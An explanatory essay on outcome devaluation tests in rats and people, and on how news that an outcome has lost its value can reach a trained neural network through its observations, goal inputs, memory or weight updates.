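# How devaluation information reaches a trained network: observations, goal inputs or weight updates

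## What an outcome devaluation test shows, and what it assumes

Outcome devaluation is a procedure from animal learning psychology that tests whether an agent performs an action for the sake of its outcome. The experimenter trains the agent to earn an outcome, usually food, makes that outcome worthless, and then observes whether the agent still works for it. Psychologists have used the test since the early 1980s to distinguish goal-directed action, which depends on the outcome's current value, from habit, which a familiar situation triggers regardless of that value.

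Researchers can in principle run the same procedure on an artificial neural network, a program that gets its behaviour from training. But a rat can learn that a food has gone bad by eating it and feeling ill, whereas a trained network has no body and, in many designs, no way to receive information that an outcome has lost its value.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, ran the three-phase experiment that became the model for later tests. In training, hungry rats pressed a lever for sucrose pellets and also received a second food whether or not they pressed. In the devaluation phase, the experimenters paired one of the foods with illness by injecting lithium chloride. They devalued the earned food for the experimental group and the other food for the control group. In the extinction test, the rats could press the lever, but pressing delivered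 no food. The rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control group.

The control group rules out nausea, or a general distaste for eating, as an explanation for the difference in pressing. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe the controls simply as rats whose pellets and illness were unpaired, which is true but understates the strength of the design. Both groups had been ill, and both had come to reject a food they knew from the experiment. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

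### Two levers, two outcomes

Most later experiments use each animal as its own control. Suppose an agent has two levers, and pressing the left one earns outcome A while pressing the right one earns outcome B. A then becomes worthless and B keeps its value. If the agent had only the left lever, a drop in pressing could come from tiredness, a full stomach or sluggishness. With two levers, these should reduce pressing on both. A drop on the left alone is much harder to explain without supposing that the agent connects pressing left with A.

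Fresno, Parkes and colleagues (2019), in *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations*, used this arrangement with grain and sucrose pellets. Over ten daily sessions, the rats went from earning a pellet with every press to earning one per twenty presses on average. Each rat then had an hour's free access to 15 grams of one of the foods, enough to take away its appetite for that food specifically, and went straight into a ten-minute extinction test with both levers available. The rats had small brain lesions, but in this first test every group clearly preferred the lever for the food it had not just eaten. The experimenters later repeated the test with the other food devalued, so a liking for one lever or one flavour could not explain the result.

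An outcome devaluation test can use a single lever. In *Domain-specific and sex-dependent behavioral alterations in the BTBR mouse model of autism*, mice ate their fill of the pellets they had earned with the lever before one test, and of ordinary grain before another. They were full both times, but only the first meal devalued the pellets.

The two-lever design is cleaner, but it also seems to make the animal more likely to pass the test. According to Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues, in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, rats trained on two action–outcome pairs tend to stay sensitive to devaluation, while training on one lever produces insensitivity more reliably. Having a choice may keep the outcomes in the animal's attention, or seeing both levers at once, after training on one at a time, may be novel enough to interrupt a habit.

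### The four premises

To get from "the agent pressed left less" to "the agent had been pressing left for the sake of A", one needs four premises:

1. The agent learned which action earns which outcome.
2. The value of A changed, and the value of B did not.
3. The agent registered the change before the test.
4. Nothing since the change has paired the action with the changed outcome. The agent has never pressed left and received the worthless A.

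Experimenters can check some of these assumptions directly. In *Impairments in goal-directed action and reversal learning in a proportion of individuals*, people tilted a vending machine left or right with a joystick to get different items. Training could end only after they correctly answered six questions in a row about which tilt gave which item, so the experimenters knew what they had learned. With rats, experimenters have to infer what the animals have learned, and they can be wrong.

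After the first test, Fresno and colleagues swapped the outcomes of the two levers, trained the rats again and repeated the devaluation. One group, with lesions that disconnected the orbitofrontal cortex from a small nucleus in the thalamus, now pressed both levers about equally. When offered both foods, these rats ate far more of the one that was still valued, so they knew which food they wanted. They seem to have lost a clear record of which lever produced it. They also pressed both levers at a low rate. In a test with a single lever and no good control, that low rate could easily have been mistaken for sensitivity to the devaluation.

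The test is run in extinction because of the last premise on the list, as some arithmetic shows. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) sets out the relevant terms from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from reward. Reward is a number measuring how good each situation is. A policy is the rule an agent uses to turn its inputs into actions, written π(a|s), the probability of action a in situation s. The value of an action is the reward the agent can expect after taking it, with later reward counting for less.

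A model-based agent computes these values when it needs them, using a world model (learned predictions of what follows from its actions) and an estimate R of the reward in each situation. The model-free agent considered here stores only the values themselves, one number Q per action.

Suppose every press pays, and A and B are each worth 1. For the model-based agent, the value of left is the probability that left leads to A, times R(A), which comes to 1 × 1. If R(A) drops to 0, the value of left is 0 at the very next choice, with no further practice. The model-free agent has Q(left) = 1 and Q(right) = 1, and nothing that happens to A away from the lever touches either number. They move only when the agent presses:

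new Q = old Q + η × (reward received − old Q)

Here η is the learning rate, and the term for future reward drops out because the trial ends with the outcome. If η is 0.1, ten presses on each lever in an extinction test reduce both stored values to about 0.35. Because the two values fall together, no preference for the right lever appears.

Now suppose the levers still deliver their outcomes during the test (a rewarded test), with A worth 0 and B worth 1. After ten presses on each lever, Q(left) is again about 0.35, but Q(right) is still 1. The agent turns away from the left lever as a goal-directed animal would, even though it contains no information about A.

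An experiment with rats shows how much the choice of test matters. Balleine and colleagues trained thirsty rats to press a lever and pull a chain in sequence, with either action first, for a sugar solution. Eight rats received an injection of lithium chloride straight after the session, and eight received it six hours later, too late to give them an aversion to the solution. In an extinction test the next day, the two groups did not differ on the first action. In a rewarded test a few days later, both groups began at similar rates, but the rats with the aversion soon performed both actions less. The rewarded test alone would have led the experimenters to conclude that the first action had been sensitive to the devaluation all along.

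Extinction may not erase the knowledge that the experimenter wants to measure. Rescorla (1996), in *Response-outcome associations remain functional through interference treatments*, cites earlier findings that devaluation still selectively depresses a response after a period in which the response earned nothing. But he also raises the possibility that the knowledge weakens and then recovers over the days that devaluation takes.

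### What a fall and a persistence imply

If all four premises hold, a selective fall in pressing means that the agent's behavior depends on information about what pressing left leads to and what A is now worth, and that it was pressing left at least partly to get A.

Persistence is harder to interpret. The usual conclusion is that the agent acts from habit. In the simplest case, the habit is a lookup response, which comes from a stored pairing of signal and action and makes no use of what the action leads to. (Psychologists disagree about whether the stored values of a model-free agent also count as habits, but this matters little in an extinction test because neither mechanism produces a selective fall.) But the conclusion rests on failing to find a selective fall, which can happen for other reasons. Watson and colleagues point out that an animal may fail to discriminate because it is confused,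 because it never learned the pairs, or because it has noticed that its actions no longer produce rewards and is trying things out. The study may also be too small to detect a real difference. Since pressing dies away during extinction, the result can even depend on how long a period the researchers analyse.

A group average can also make a sample look goal-directed when most participants show little or no preference for the valued reward. Watson and colleagues describe a human study from 2021 in which about a third of the participants favoured the valued reward and the rest responded about equally for both rewards. The group still showed a significant effect, so researchers using the standard analysis would have classified the sample as goal-directed.

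Watson and colleagues discuss another objection, from the psychologist De Houwer. Regular cinemagoers will eat stale popcorn in a cinema, which researchers have treated as a classic case of habit. De Houwer suggests that they may eat it because popcorn is part of a proper evening at the cinema, whether or not it is stale. Watson and colleagues aren't persuaded that all behaviour works this way (people do drive to work by mistake on a Saturday). Still, in any particular test, the agent may be pursuing some aspect of the outcome that the experimenter hasn't devalued.

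These interpretations assume that the agent registered the change. If it didn't, we can infer almost nothing from persistence. For example, if the model-based agent receives no information about the change, its R(A) stays at 1. Its world model is accurate and it presses left in order to get A, yet it behaves exactly like an agent with a lookup response. A selective fall would be unexpected in this case, and it would be sensible to check whether the procedure had accidentally given the agent information about the change.

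### Checking that the animal registered the change

To check that the devaluation had worked, Fresno and colleagues ran a consumption test after the extinction test. They put the rats back in a feeding cage with 10 grams of each food for ten minutes and weighed what they ate. If a rat eats the valued food and leaves the other, the devaluation worked. If it eats both, the lever result can't be interpreted. The consumption test is an uptake check, a separate measurement of whether the agent has registered the outcome's new value.

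The consumption test is a good but imperfect check, because the rat tastes the food during it but not while pressing the lever. Balleine and colleagues argue that after a food is paired with illness once, a rat may have to taste it again before its lever pressing changes, a process they call incentive learning. If so, a rat could press steadily for sugar, then reject it at the first taste in the consumption test. The check would come out positive even though the rat did not know, while pressing, that the sugar had lost its value.

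Experiments on people can check whether participants know about the devaluation before testing their choices. In *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control*, participants earned gold and silver coins, and the experimenters then told them that the piggy bank for one kind was full. Each participant next picked ten coins from a mixed display, and the number of still-valued coins among the ten gave a consumption score. In the choice test that followed, they had 90 seconds to swipe for coins they could not see. Someone who picks the still-valued coins from the display but then swipes for the devalued ones knows about the devaluation and is not acting on it.

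### From animals to trained networks

People want to run the test on artificial agents largely to find out whether an agent's goals are instrumental or intrinsic. An agent pursues an instrumental goal only as a means to something else, and an intrinsic goal for its own sake. Suppose outcome A is a token that buys food, and an agent learns to press left for tokens. Then the shop closes for good. If the agent wanted tokens only for the food, it should stop pressing once it knows the shop has closed. If it keeps pressing, it may now value tokens for their own sake, or it may just have a habit of pressing left. Distinguishing these explanations would take a further test, such as removing the lever and seeing whether the agent takes up a new way of getting tokens.

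The condition "once it knows about the shop" is hard to meet with a neural network. A neural network is in effect a very large formula, and its weights are the numbers in that formula, set during training, that determine how it responds to inputs. In reinforcement learning, the training program computes a reward after the network acts and adjusts the weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The reward often exists only in that program and is never one of the network's inputs. Once training ends and the weights stop changing, the network is called frozen.

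The most obvious way to devalue A is to change its reward from 1 to 0 in the program. When the frozen network is then tested again, it has the same weights and receives the same inputs as before, so it computes the same probabilities for left and right. It will keep pressing left whether it has an excellent world model or only a lookup response, so the experimenter can predict the result without running the test.

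The test result is informative only if the network receives the information that A has lost its value. This information can come through observations, the network's ordinary inputs. For example, A might look different now, or a sentence in the text the network reads might mention that A is worthless. Some networks also have a goal input, a signal separate from the description of the surroundings that specifies what is currently worth pursuing, and the experimenter can change it. The experimenter can also unfreeze the network and train it further, so that the information arrives as a weight update. Weight updates need particular care because the weights also hold the policy being tested. If the further training lets the network press left and collect the worthless A, it can teach the network directly to avoid the lever, as a rewarded test does.

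## How satiety and illness change an outcome's value for an animal

Information about a changed outcome can also fail to affect an animal's behaviour. A rat's body registers hunger, thirst and nausea, but these don't automatically change how often it presses a lever. A rat that fell ill after drinking sugar water may still press the lever for more the next day, and cut back only after tasting it again.

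### Satiety passes, an aversion lasts

Experimenters usually devalue a food by letting the animal eat its fill of it or by pairing it with illness. In *Junk Food Exposure Disrupts Selection of Food-Seeking Actions in Rats*, each rat ate its fill of one food before a first extinction test and of another food before a second test 48 hours later. The second test depends on the first food having regained its value by then.

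*Sex-biased effects of outcome devaluation by sensory-specific satiety on Pavlovian-conditioned behavior* describes an aversion as semi-permanent and satiety as temporary and reversible, which was one reason the experimenters chose satiety. Satiety also let them devalue the sucrose inside the test chamber without disturbing the rats. A drawback is that any meal may slightly lower an animal's general motivation. Rats that had just drunk as much sucrose as they wanted responded less to a tone that signalled sucrose, but rats that had drunk maltodextrin, a different carbohydrate, also responded slightly less.

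The two procedures also differ in where the information is held during the test. A sated rat is still full while it presses the lever, so its bodily state can influence every press. A rat with an aversion is typically tested a day or more after the injection, when the illness has passed and only a memory connects the food with being ill. For a neural network, the nearest equivalents would be a signal in the input during the test and a weight change from earlier training.

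This contrast is imperfect because a rat that fills up on sucrose keeps tasting it as its appetite fades, so it can learn during the meal what sucrose is like when it is full. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, point out that this makes it hard to guarantee a new combination of food and bodily state in satiety experiments. To isolate the effect of the bodily state, experimenters have to change it without letting the animal taste the reward. For example, they can fill a rat with its ordinary feed, or train it hungry and test it thirsty.

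A change in bodily state alone often has very little effect on lever pressing. According to *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, rats that learned to press for food while hungry do not immediately press less once they are well fed, nor do rats that learned while well fed immediately press more once they are hungry. Their pressing changes only after they have eaten the food in the new state, so incentive learning matters here as well as after illness.

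### Whether one illness is enough

Psychologists have proposed two accounts of how illness devalues a food. On the signalling account, a rat learns that sucrose predicts illness, much as it might learn that a tone predicts a shock, and so it stops pressing a lever for sucrose. On the incentive learning account, which draws on John Garcia's theory of taste aversion, pairing sucrose with illness creates only a latent connection between the sucrose and the bodily processes that the illness activated. This connection doesn't affect lever pressing until the rat tastes sucrose again, finds it unpleasant, and learns from this that sucrose has lost its value.

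Anthony Dickinson, one of the psychologists behind the incentive learning account, has described a similar experience. On holiday in Sicily, he ate watermelon in the afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and went to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was close enough to see the fruit on the stalls, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth.

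Adams and Dickinson's original experiment could not separate the two accounts, because they paired the pellets with illness several times. From the second pairing onwards, the rats were eating pellets that had already made them ill, so incentive learning could have occurred before the test.

Balleine and Dickinson therefore used a single pairing in experiments published in 1991. Thirsty rats pressed a lever for sucrose in one session and received lithium chloride either immediately or after a delay. Only some of the rats tasted the sucrose again before an extinction test. If sucrose had become a signal for illness, one immediate injection should have reduced pressing in both groups, whether or not they had tasted it again. As Balleine and colleagues recount, it reduced pressing only in the rats that had, and further experiments in 1992 gave the same result.

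The rats that did not taste the sucrose a second time had learned to press in exactly the same way as the rats that passed the test. The two groups differed only in whether they had found out what the sucrose was now like. In an ordinary devaluation test, however, the first group would have looked as if they were pressing out of habit.

Rescorla obtained contrary results in 1992 and 1994. His hungry rats worked a lever and a chain, one for pellets and the other for sucrose solution. He then paired one outcome with illness once and gave the rats a choice between the two actions in extinction. They performed less of the action that had earned the outcome paired with illness, even though they hadn't tasted that outcome since.

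### Distance from the food

A small difference in equipment suggested a way to reconcile these findings. In Balleine and Dickinson's chambers, a rat had to press the lever and then push open a panel to reach the reward. Rescorla's chambers had no panel, so lever pressing was one action closer to the food. Balleine and Dickinson had also recorded panel pushing, which fell after a single illness whether or not the rats had tasted the sucrose again, as lever pressing and chain pulling did in Rescorla's experiments.

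In 1995, Balleine and other colleagues tested whether an action's distance from the food mattered. When they removed the panel, lever pressing became immediately sensitive to changes in hunger. They also trained rats to perform two actions in a fixed order for food pellets, then let them eat their ordinary feed until they were full. The rats performed the action nearer the food less often but kept performing the earlier one. Rats that had eaten the pellets while full before the test also performed the earlier action less often.

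The 2005 experiments with a lever and a chain tested whether illness has the same pattern of effects. In the first experiment, the rats learned the sequence over 15 sessions with water as the reward. They then earned a 20 per cent sucrose solution in a single half-hour session and received an injection either immediately or six hours later. Because they earned sucrose in only one session, this was the only injection that could pair it with illness. The experimenters fixed the panels open so that pushing them would not add a step to the sequence.

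The rats had learned the order of the actions. During the sucrose session, they were most likely to perform the second action in the two seconds after the first, while performing the second did not affect how soon they performed the first. Before the injection, the groups performed each action at similar rates, around six times per minute.

In the extinction test, the immediate injection left the first action unchanged but clearly reduced the second. This could mean that the first action never depended on the sucrose. Both actions fell later in the rewarded test, but that doesn't rule this out, because by then the rats were receiving the sucrose for their work.

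A second experiment gave better evidence. Sixteen new rats learned the same sequence, and all of them received lithium chloride immediately after the sucrose session. The next day, the experimenters removed the levers and chains and put the rats back in the chambers for about half an hour. Eight rats received thirty small servings of sucrose, and the other eight received thirty servings of water. An extinction test followed a day later. Together, the two experiments gave this pattern:

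| Treatment after the sucrose session | First action in extinction | Second action in extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Injection six hours later | Maintained | Maintained |
| Immediate injection | Maintained | Reduced |
| Immediate injection, then water | Maintained | Reduced |
| Immediate injection, then sucrose again | Reduced | Reduced |

Tasting the sucrose again away from the lever and chain reduced the first action, so that action must have depended on the sucrose in some way. Balleine and colleagues also considered whether the extra servings had simply strengthened the aversion by reminding the rats of it. But the two groups did not differ in a later rewarded test, which suggests that their aversions were about equally strong.

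No group in this experiment tasted the sucrose again without an aversion, so the free servings might have reduced the first action for some other reason. The 1991 experiments make this less likely because they included rats with delayed injections. With only eight rats in each group, the failure to find an effect of illness on the first action is weaker evidence than the effect of the second taste.

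It is less clear why an action's distance from the food matters. The action nearer the food may be associated with the sucrose's most noticeable features, such as its sweetness, and the earlier action with less noticeable ones. Illness might at first make mainly the noticeable features unpleasant. When the rat tastes the sucrose again, it experiences all the features together, and the unpleasantness could spread to the rest.

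The two actions may instead depend on different processes. In Pavlovian learning, an animal learns that one event predicts another, whatever the animal does. The rat could learn that the sight of the second lever or chain predicts sucrose, and this could encourage the second action. Illness might remove this encouragement at once, while the first action would depend on the value the rat had learned by tasting the sucrose.

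Corbit and Balleine found some support for this view in 2003. A cue they had separately paired with food increased how often rats performed the action nearer the reward, but not the earlier action. Corbit, Muir and Balleine had also found that damage to different parts of the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the forebrain, affected the two processes separately. Rats with damage to its shell no longer responded more when a food cue appeared but remained sensitive to devaluation by satiety. Damage to its core had the opposite effects.

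If the Pavlovian explanation is right, a selective fall in pressing is harder to interpret. Suppose the left lever, as an object, has come to predict outcome A. After A loses its value, the rat may find the left lever less attractive and press it less, without using any knowledge that pressing produces A. The rat's behaviour would still depend on A's current value, so a lookup response could not explain the result. But the test would not show that the rat pressed *in order to* get A.

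### Sugar water for thirst, salt water for salt hunger

Rats also have to learn how some foods satisfy their bodily needs. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* describes an experiment in which hungry rats learned two actions, one for food pellets and the other for a sucrose solution. When the experimenters then made them thirsty, the rats performed more of the sucrose action only if they had previously drunk the solution while thirsty.

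A model-based agent, which works out an action's value from its predicted outcome, would have the same difficulty if it learned rewards only from experience. Its reward estimate, R, would have to depend on both the outcome and the agent's bodily state. A rat that has drunk sucrose solution only while hungry has an estimate for R(sucrose, hungry) but no reliable one for R(sucrose, thirsty). When thirsty, it may know which action produces the solution and still have no reason to prefer that action. The rat can get the missing estimate by drinking the solution while thirsty.

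Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, found that rats could respond appropriately to salt without any such experience. In their experiment with twelve rats, whenever a particular metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, an implanted tube delivered a pulse of water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. Another lever signalled sucrose in the same way, and a third signalled nothing. Pressing the levers did not change what the rats received. The rats soon approached and nibbled the sucrose lever, and they turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

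After at least fifty pairings, the experimenters injected drugs that mimic the body's signals of severe salt shortage, a state that was new to the rats. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it over ten times as much as on any previous day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change. The rats did not taste the salt water again until later that day, when their tongue movements indicated that they now liked it.

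The attraction also faded without further tasting of the strong solution. The rats had free access to weaker salt water for several days, until their salt levels returned to normal. When they were tested again, the salt lever had become partly repellent again. They had liked the very strong solution the last time they tasted it, and a stored value from that experience would have kept the lever attractive, so their current bodily state must have mattered.

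The state may not have been entirely new to the rats. Laboratory rats may at times have been slightly short of salt while eating faintly salty feed, and they could have generalised from that. But they would have had to generalise a long way, to a solution that had disgusted them every time they tasted it.

The choice of sugar or salt probably doesn't fully explain the difference between the thirst and salt experiments. Robinson and Berridge cite earlier reports that salt-hungry rats didn't pursue actions that would obtain salt water until they had tasted it while salt-hungry. In other experiments, salt-hungry rats immediately pressed more on a lever near which they had received salt water, but they may have done so without knowing what the lever produced.

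In 1983, Dickinson and Nicholas tested whether salt-hungry rats press a lever more because pressing had earned them salt. Some rats had earned salt water by pressing and received plain water free, while others had earned plain water and received salt water free. When the rats later became salt-hungry, both groups pressed equally often. The rise in pressing depended on having received salt in that chamber, not on what pressing had earned. Without the second group, the experimenters could easily have concluded that the rats were pressing for salt.

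### Why the salt cue needed no new taste

One speculative hypothesis, which its author fitted to results that were already known, explains the thirst and salt results by two pathways in the brain. The first pathway uses a general prediction of how rewarding something will be. This prediction can take bodily feelings such as thirst into account, but the brain learns it from past experience, so a rat that has never drunk sucrose solution while thirsty has had no chance to learn that the solution is more rewarding in that state.

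The second pathway starts from more specific predictions, for example that a salty taste is about to arrive. The brain learns these predictions too, but sends them to largely innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem. One such circuit could make salt attractive whenever the body is short of it, so the rat would not have to discover this by tasting. On this hypothesis, the salt lever triggers the same prediction of saltiness before and after the injection, but the innate circuits respond to it differently.

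The hypothesis also assumes that these specific predictions weaken quickly when a delay or another action comes before the outcome. In the salt experiment, the taste followed the lever's appearance within seconds. In the thirst experiment, the rat had to press or pull, go to where the reward arrived and then drink. This weakening could also explain why illness immediately reduced only the last action in a sequence, and why Dickinson set out for watermelon and felt sick only when he reached the stalls.

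Other explanations remain possible. Rats might have built-in reactions to salt that they lack for sucrose solution, or they might generalise from past experience in ways the experimenter didn't foresee. For example, Shipley and Colwill failed to reproduce the thirst result in 1996. They used a more dilute sugar solution, and their rats favoured it when thirsty without having drunk it in that state before. Dickinson and Balleine suggested that the weak solution tasted enough like water for the rats to generalise from their experience of drinking water while thirsty.

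Dayan and Berridge analyze the salt experiment using the distinction between model-based and model-free learning. The value stored for the salt lever was negative, so a model-free system should have kept the rats away from it. A model that relied on memories of how pleasant the salt had been would also have kept them away, since all those memories were bad. Dayan and Berridge conclude that the lever must have evoked the *identity* of the outcome, its saltiness, separately from its past value. The rat's bodily state could then give this saltiness a new value.

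They discuss an earlier mathematical model by Zhang and colleagues that describes the size of such changes. In a simplified form that leaves out later rewards, it is:

motivational value = r + log κ

Here r is the learned value of the cue and κ (kappa) represents the current state of the body and brain. In the state in which the rat was trained, κ is 1 and log κ is 0, so the learned value stays as it was. Suppose the salt lever has a learned value of −2. If salt shortage raises κ to 150, the natural logarithm of κ is about 5, and the lever's value becomes about +3. (Simply multiplying −2 by a positive κ would never make it positive.)

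The formula describes the reversal but does not explain how the brain produces it. κ has to change the value of the salt lever but not that of the sucrose lever, which requires information about what each lever predicts. Dayan and Berridge acknowledge that nobody has yet proposed a full algorithm for this.

A rat might need to taste an outcome again before changing its actions because the system controlling goal-directed actions takes its values from remembered experience. Daw, Niv and Dayan suggested another explanation in 2005. The model-based system might already be able to work out the new value, but with little certainty, because the bodily state is new. A competing model-free habit has no information about the change, so its certainty does not fall. If the more certain system controls behaviour, the habit stays in control until tasting the outcome makes the new value more certain.

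A rat that keeps pressing the lever after devaluation may lack the new value, or it may have the value but not act on it. An extinction test given before the rat tastes the outcome again can't distinguish these cases. A consumption test can't either, because it supplies that taste.

Persistence after long training can also have a different cause. Dayan and Berridge suggest that an animal's representation of an outcome may become less specific with practice, changing from a particular sucrose pellet to something more like "tasty food", which they call defocusing. An animal that works for tasty food in general may continue after one particular food has lost its value, even though it still acts for the sake of an outcome. They think this may be more likely after illness than after a change in appetite. Illness adds a new association to the many the food already has, while a bodily state may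 act more directly on the brain's motivational circuits.

Holland (2004) found that after a food was devalued, a cue for it made rats put their heads into the food dish less often than before, but still increased how often they performed the action that had earned the food. The cue may have called up a detailed representation of the food when it prompted the rats to check the dish, and a vaguer one when it prompted the action.

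Responses to cues that are further removed from the food also resist devaluation. If a light predicts food, devaluing the food usually changes an animal's response to the light at once, but it has less effect on the response to a tone that has only ever predicted the light. Researchers have taken this to mean that the tone triggers a learned response directly, without bringing the food to mind. An action that earns tokens the animal can exchange for food is similarly one step further from the food than the tokens are, so the animal might keep working for tokens for a while after the food has lost its value. That alone would not show that it had come to want tokens for their own sake.

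### Remembering the taste

Satiety is present throughout the test, but its effect on an animal's actions still depends on memory. *The effect of lesions of the insular cortex on instrumental conditioning* (2000) reports three experiments on rats with damage to the part of the cortex that processes taste. These rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain normally, but after eating their fill of one food, they reduced the action that had earned it less than rats without the damage did. This deficit appeared in extinction but not when the actions delivered food during the test.

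The damaged rats had learned which action earned which food, since a separate experiment found no difference between them and intact rats in this learning. In another experiment, the experimenters gave the rats an incentive learning treatment while they were not hungry. This treatment also failed to influence the damaged rats when they were tested in extinction, without food, but it did influence them when food was available during the test.

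The likely explanation is that the insular cortex helps to store the taste of a food and, with it, the food's value. A rat cannot work out which of two levers to avoid from fullness alone. It has to remember which food each lever produces and how appealing that food was at the end of the meal. In a rewarded test it can taste the food again, so it needs the memory less. A sated rat's test result therefore depends on both its bodily state and its memory, and an experimenter who knows only that the rat is full does not know whether it can use information about the food's lower value.

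Revaluation driven by salt hunger may rely on more basic brain mechanisms. Dayan and Berridge mention an earlier finding that rats whose entire neocortex had been removed could still revalue what they had learned about salt once they became salt-hungry. The insular cortex is part of the neocortex, so this kind of revaluation cannot depend on it.

### When the procedure changes the behaviour

Satiety and illness also differ in how strongly they devalue a food. After a large meal an animal may merely be indifferent to more of it, while an aversion can make the food disgusting. In 2010, Schwabe and Wolf reported that stressed people did not change their behaviour after satiety devalued a food, which suggested that stress makes behaviour more habitual. When other researchers later used taste aversion instead, stressed participants did change their behaviour. The original participants may have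 been acting from a habit that stops when the outcome is bad enough, or not from habit at all.

The size of the meal may matter less. In the experiment by Fresno and colleagues, one group of rats ate an average of 9.9 grams during the hour of free feeding and the other ate 5.5 grams, but both showed similar preferences for the lever whose food was still valued. The groups also had different brain lesions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of meal size, but it suggests that experimenters need not match the amounts exactly.

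Feeding an animal before the test can complicate the result. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) reviews an experiment in which Bouton and his colleagues trained rats until pressing a lever for pellets had become a habit, then gave them an aversion to the pellets. In the extinction test, these rats pressed as much as controls without the aversion, as expected of a habit.

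Another set of rats had the same training but received an unexpected 30-minute meal in their home cages just before the test. The meal was a different kind of pellet, so it gave them no information about the pellets they had been working for. This time, the rats with the aversion pressed less than the controls. The meal had apparently turned the habit back into a goal-directed action.

Other surprises had similar effects. The change occurred when the experimenters switched the reward from grain to sucrose, or the reverse, for a single session before devaluing the original food, and when they tested a habit in a different chamber from the one where the rats had learned it. In the chamber experiments, they had devalued the food in every chamber they used, so the rats' aversion was not tied to one place.

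Bouton offers two possible explanations. A surprising meal may act as a change of context, and habits appear to depend more on context than goal-directed actions do. Or the surprise may make the rat pay attention to what it is doing, which could be enough to remind it of the outcome. On either explanation, the rat still knew what the lever produced while it was pressing out of habit.

This creates a problem for satiety tests, because they normally begin with a meal. A rat might press out of habit on every ordinary day and become goal-directed only because the experimenter fed it just before the test. Feeding control rats a different food would not solve the problem, since a different food restored goal-directed behaviour in Bouton's experiment. Experimenters could instead feed the rats before several ordinary training sessions, so that a meal is no longer a surprise, or devalue the food with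 illness and leave enough time between the last injection and the test.

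## What can still change in a frozen network

A meal, an illness, a second taste or a simple surprise can change how much a rat presses a lever, and experimenters cannot list everything else that might. For a frozen network they can. At each step, the network computes a probability for every action a:

π(a | w, o, g, m)

The network's actions depend on its weights w, the current observation o, the goal input g (if it has one), and its memory m, which is everything it carries over from earlier in the episode. An episode is one run of the task, from a fresh start to the end. Freezing the network fixes w, so news that an outcome has lost its value can affect the actions only through o, g or m.

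### Same inputs, same behaviour

Suppose an experimenter trains a network on the two levers, freezes it and makes two copies. For one copy, outcome A keeps its reward of 1. For the other, the experimenter sets A's reward to 0 in the training program and changes nothing else. The experimenter then runs an extinction test on both copies.

When the test begins, the copies have the same weights, observation, goal input and memory, so they have the same probability of pressing left. If both press left, they receive the same next observation, because a press delivers nothing in extinction, and they update their memories in the same way. Their second choices therefore also have the same probabilities, and so on to the end of the test. If the program picks actions at random, the copies may press different levers on a given run, but any sequence of presses is equally likely for both. This argument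 doesn't involve A's reward because the formula doesn't include it.

What the network has learned makes no difference either. Suppose one network has a world model, another has only a lookup response, and each presses left half the time. After the experimenter sets A's reward to 0, each network will still press left about 100 times in 200 presses, give or take about 7. The same will happen if the experimenter devalues B instead. More presses would only bring the share closer to half. Taken at face value, this persistence would suggest that both networks had formed a habit.

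Adding reward to the network's inputs doesn't provide information about devaluation during the extinction test. Outcome A is never delivered in the test, so the reward input is 0 after every press, whatever A would have been worth.

In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a network to choose between two options that gave rewards with different probabilities, and drew new probabilities for every episode of 100 choices. The network received its last action, its last reward and the trial number as inputs. After 20,000 episodes, they froze the weights by setting the learning rate to zero, and the network could still find the better option during a new episode. When they removed the reward input and kept the others, it performed at chance, because neither the trial number nor its past actions contain any information about which option is better.

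### What different networks can retain

A feedforward network computes each action from its current input alone, so m is empty. If a sign marking A as worthless is visible only at the first step, it has no influence on the second choice. The sign has to be visible at every step where the experimenter wants it to affect the choice.

A recurrent network also has an internal state, a set of numbers that it updates at every step and uses at the next. Its action can therefore depend on every observation, action and reward since the episode began. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues reset the internal state at the start of each episode, so it carried nothing over from earlier episodes. If an experimenter devalues A in one episode and runs the test in the next, such a reset erases the internal state's record of the devaluation before the test.

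A rat can keep an aversion overnight because learning has changed its brain. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes work by Hattori and colleagues on animals that had to keep relearning which option was better. Learning across sessions relied on changes in the connections between neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, while learning within a session relied on ongoing activity there. In a frozen recurrent network, the activity can still change but the connection weights can't.

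A language model's memory is the text in its context. This text can describe the change ("the shop has closed and tokens no longer buy food"), and it remains available until someone removes it or the context runs out of room. The goal is usually text too, so it can be hard to separate the observation o from the goal g.

News in the context may still have no effect, because a network can behave the same way on different inputs. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced the description of a language agent's task and measured how far the agent continued with actions suited to the old task. Ordinary reinforcement learning increased this persistence in all three environments tested. It also lowered the model's attention to the task description, meaning the weight this text has when the model computes its next output. An additional training objective based on altered task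 descriptions reduced the persistence in all three environments, so at least some of the problem came from the training. The model, Qwen3-4B, was small, and the effect may be weaker in larger ones.

An agent with external notes can save text outside the network and load it into its context later. The notes remain after an episode ends, so they can carry information from the devaluation phase to a test the next day. They can also preserve outdated information. If the agent wrote "left gives a high reward" during training and opens that note during the test, it may keep pressing left even though its context also contains newer information that A is worthless.

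Some agents combine a network with a search program that looks up the reward of each outcome while it plans. Changing A's reward in that program does affect the agent, because the reward functions as a goal input.

### Changes before and after the policy is chosen

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) provides general terms for this problem. An intervention is a change from outside a system. Agents can take a pre-policy intervention into account because they know about it when they choose their policies. After a post-policy intervention, they keep the policies they had, because they chose them without knowing about the change.

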